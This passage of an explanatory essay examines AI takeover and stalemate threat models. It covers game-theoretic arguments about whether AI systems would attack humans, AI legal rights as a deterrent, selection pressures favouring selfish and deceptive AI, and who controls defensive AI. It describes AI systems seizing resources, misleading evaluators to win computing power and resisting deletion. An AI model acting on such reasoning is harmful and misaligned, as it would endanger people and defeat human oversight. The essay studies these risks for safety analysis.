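Attacking pays more whatever the other side does, so both attack and get 1,000, although both would have got 3,000 from peace.

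A contract not to attack wouldn't solve this, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be deleted would do much good. It would benefit AI systems only at humans' expense, so the systems might expect people to withdraw it later. They propose instead letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies already can. A system could then trade a vaccine design for computing time, and a court could enforce a deal of that size.

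In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, which is more than it could get from a successful attack. Since an attack would end the trading, both sides do better if they keep trading.

This result depends on patience. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just increase the number of trades needed. But if each trade counts for γ times as much as the one before, even an endless series of trades is worth 3/(1 − γ), which exceeds 5,000 only if γ is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, a system that valued next year's trades at less than about 80% of this year's would do better to attack. The problem would be much smaller if the two sides made thousands of trades a day.

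Each side also needs some confidence in the other, because both attacking remains a stable outcome. Let *V* be the total value of trading to one side and *p* the chance that the other side attacks. Trading is better only if

(1 − *p*)(*V* − 5,000) > 1,000*p*

If *V* is 10,000, trading is better unless the chance of an attack is above 83%. If *V* is 5,100, attacking first is better even when that chance is only 10%. Salib and Goldstein think granting the rights would itself help, because it would show AI systems that people meant to cooperate.

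### What people would have to sell

At first, people could sell the machines computers and other resources. Once the machines had enough of these, people would mainly have their labour to offer. Salib and Goldstein argue that human labour could keep its value even if AI were better at every job, because of *comparative advantage*. For example, a busy lawyer may hire an accountant who is slower at tax returns than she is, because she can earn more by spending that time in court.

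Salib and Goldstein's AI example is a system whose goal is to find as many prime numbers as possible. Suppose that repairing its own servers would use computer chips that could otherwise find 100 primes. A human will do the repair in return for electricity that would have helped find only 5, so the system hires the human. But if electricity, rather than chips, limits the search, the system has less reason to hire people, who need energy to live. They accept that the system would then do better to take the power supply and let humans "starve in the dark". They hope that a very capable system would find new sources of energy, perhaps fusion, and so would be short of chips instead.

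Comparative advantage explains why a machine might hire people instead of doing the work itself, but not why it would let them keep their land and power stations, so Salib and Goldstein also rely on the losses a war would cause. People could destroy resources as they retreated, or set up an automatic system to destroy those resources after a takeover.

As in the earlier example of rising and declining systems, if war would destroy 20% of all resources, there are peace deals that both sides would prefer to fighting. But the terms depend on each side's chance of winning. If the AI had a 95% chance, it would expect 76% of the resources from war and humans would expect 4%, so a deal would leave humans with between 4% and 24%. If the AI were certain to win without destroying anything, it would have no reason to leave humans even 4%. Salib and Goldstein agree that their proposal would fail against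 a sufficiently powerful system.

A stalemate could make attacking people riskier for an AI system, because any damage it suffered in the fighting would leave it weaker against its rivals. The model doesn't capture this effect because it treats all AI systems as a single player. For the same reason, it can't show whether rivals would agree to share what they took from people.

People could also lose control without a war. If AI systems began with 1% of the world's wealth, and their wealth grew by 20% a year while people's grew by 3%, they would own more than half of it after about 30 years without breaking any contracts. Salib and Goldstein propose attaching duties to the rights, such as a ban on using wealth to become more dangerous. Fines could deter a system that had property to lose. But this would work only while people controlled the courts, which might be hard to ensure once machines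 owned most of the economy.

### Would competition produce selfish machines?

A balance between today's systems might not last once their successors arrive. Geoffrey Hinton argues that competition between superintelligent systems would work like evolution. The systems that took the most resources would become the most intelligent, and the most aggressive would win. Power-seeking would spread this way if systems that happened to gain power left more successors. Unlike instrumental convergence, this process doesn't require any system to work out that power would help it.

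Dan Hendrycks developed this argument at length in 2023. Natural selection needs three conditions, which Hendrycks takes from the biologist Richard Lewontin:

- **Variation.** Companies adapt AI systems to different jobs and give them different limits. One might tell its agents not to break the law, and another might tell them not to get caught. But many agents are copies of a few models, so they vary less than their number suggests.
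- **Inheritance.** New models reuse the designs, data and code of old ones, and may learn from their output. Hendrycks notes that successors only have to resemble their predecessors, not copy them exactly.
- **Differences in survival.** Developers copy successful models and retire unpopular ones. An agent that a company has built into its daily operations is also harder to switch off than one it can easily do without.

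AI systems meet all three conditions to some extent. Hendrycks concludes that the most influential systems will probably be selfish, meaning that they spread at others' expense, whether or not they intend to.

Whether that follows depends on what happens between one generation and the next. The biologist George Price found an equation for how the average of any trait changes under selection. In the form given by Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, it is

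change in average *z* = Cov(*f*/*F*, *z*) + average of (*z*′ − *z*)

Here *z* measures the trait, *f* is a system's fitness (how much it reproduces), and *F* is the average fitness. The covariance is positive if systems with more of the trait reproduce more. The last term is the average difference in the trait between a system and its successors, whose value is *z*′, weighted toward systems with more successors.

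Suppose 10% of AI systems are selfish, and each leaves 10% more successors than other systems do. If nobody intervenes, selfish systems make up 10.9% of the next generation and more than half after 24 generations. If developers correct one in ten of the selfish successors, the share falls to 9.8% in the next generation and keeps falling. If they correct only one in twenty, it rises and eventually settles at 45%. So developers don't need to catch every selfish system, but a small drop in the fraction they correct could make the selfish share grow instead of shrink.

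Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, models AI systems that design their own successors while people decide how much computing power each receives. Fitness doesn't have to rise, because a system can design a worse successor. But it approaches the highest level the systems can reach if fitness has an upper limit and every system has at least some minimum chance of starting a line of successors just like itself.

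That could be dangerous if people are easy to fool. Suppose one system does work worth 8 and reports it honestly, while another does work worth 7 but misleads its evaluators into overrating it by 3. The second appears to be worth 10, so it gets more computing power even though it is less useful. Harris shows that selection then favours both ability and deception, and suggests using objective tests instead of human judgement. Such tests would be easier to devise for mathematics than for honesty or concern for people. The model leaves out communication between AI systems, so it can't be used to predict how rivals would respond to one another.

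### Breeders and wild animals

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that dogs also meet Lewontin's conditions, since they vary, inherit their traits and differ in how many offspring they have. Yet many breeds are gentle and obedient because people decided which dogs could mate. Developers similarly decide which AI systems to release, copy or withdraw. If they reject aggressive and deceitful ones, competition could favour obedience.

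Companies might relax their standards to beat their competitors, but Boudry and Friederich point out that aviation and nuclear power became safer in competitive markets. Passengers, regulators and courts punished companies for accidents. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing, for example, exposed serious security failures at the airline Pan Am and contributed to its bankruptcy.

The aviation example is encouraging as long as customers can see the failures, but an AI system, unlike an aeroplane, might hide its faults. Boudry and Friederich answer that a system would have to be selfish already to hide its selfishness, so deception can't explain how it became selfish. That may be true of deliberate concealment, but in Harris's model, systems that mislead their evaluators spread even if they do so unintentionally.

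Boudry and Friederich also acknowledge that domesticated AI can still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for killing. They agree with Hendrycks about systems that "go feral", meaning they copy themselves and compete for resources without human supervision. Downloadable models are partly feral, like house cats, most of which choose their own mates. People still decide which of these models to run, but a developer can't withdraw one that turns out badly.

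People may also do less of the breeding of AI systems in future. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) mentions several projects, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, that use AI to produce and test new AI agents and keep the better ones.

Boudry and Friederich expect that very intelligent machines would plan their own successors instead of leaving them to blind selection. But a machine in a stalemate would also have to plan for its rivals, and spending 5% of its resources on people's welfare would leave it less for keeping up with them. Hendrycks's argument is most worrying in a stalemate between autonomous rivals, because nobody outside the competition would be breeding the machines for gentleness.

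### Who gives the orders?

If people do remain the breeders, the result depends on which people they are. Defenders could obey many different groups or only a few.

| Arrangement | Who decides what the machines do | What protects ordinary people | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders that obey many different people | Many governments, companies and other groups | Any group that tries to seize power faces the others' defenders | One attack succeeds before the others can stop it |
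| Defenders that obey a few people | A handful of owners or officials | The owners' goodwill, and any laws they still have to obey | The owners use the defenders to rule everyone else |
| Autonomous rivals | The machines | Whatever people can still offer or threaten | The machines divide what people have, or stop needing them |

Bengio wants to prevent any single person, company or government from abusing the power of advanced AI. A company might use AI to capture its government, a government to oppress its citizens, or a country to dominate others. Bengio treats this as a separate problem from getting AI systems to behave as intended. A defensive AI that did exactly what its owner wanted could make such abuse worse, even though it behaved as intended.

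Rulers now need soldiers, police officers and officials, who can refuse orders, and workers, who can strike. If obedient machines did all these jobs, citizens would have little left to offer rulers or threaten them with. They would have about as little power over the machines' owners as humanity would have over autonomous machines. Two countries defended by such machines might fully deter each other while their citizens had no protection from their own governments.

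Spreading control more widely has its own risks. Suppose each group with a defender has a 1% chance of trying to seize power with it. With only one group, the risk is 1%, but nobody could stop an attempt. With 100 groups, there is a 63% chance that at least one will try, so the others would have to stop about 99% of attempts to bring the total risk below 1%. But a group that faces no opposition is probably more tempted. If a lone group's chance of trying were 20%, having 100 groups would be safer as long as they stopped more than about 78% of attempts. The case for spreading control is therefore much stronger when defence is easy and people can recover from an attack.

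Many groups could instead share one set of defenders and require joint approval before using them. That would make abuse harder, but might make the defenders too slow to stop an attack. It would also take a lot of cooperation between governments and companies. Bengio observes that if they could coordinate perfectly, they could agree not to run experiments that might produce an uncontrollable system, and would no longer absolutely need a solution to the technical problem.

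The rights Salib and Goldstein propose for AI systems would weaken the owners, who could no longer take everything their systems earned or delete them at will. But they would do this by making the machines more independent, which would bring the third arrangement closer. Someone who fears a few powerful owners more than autonomous machines might accept that. The rights would be hard to withdraw, because doing so would restore the machines' reason to attack.
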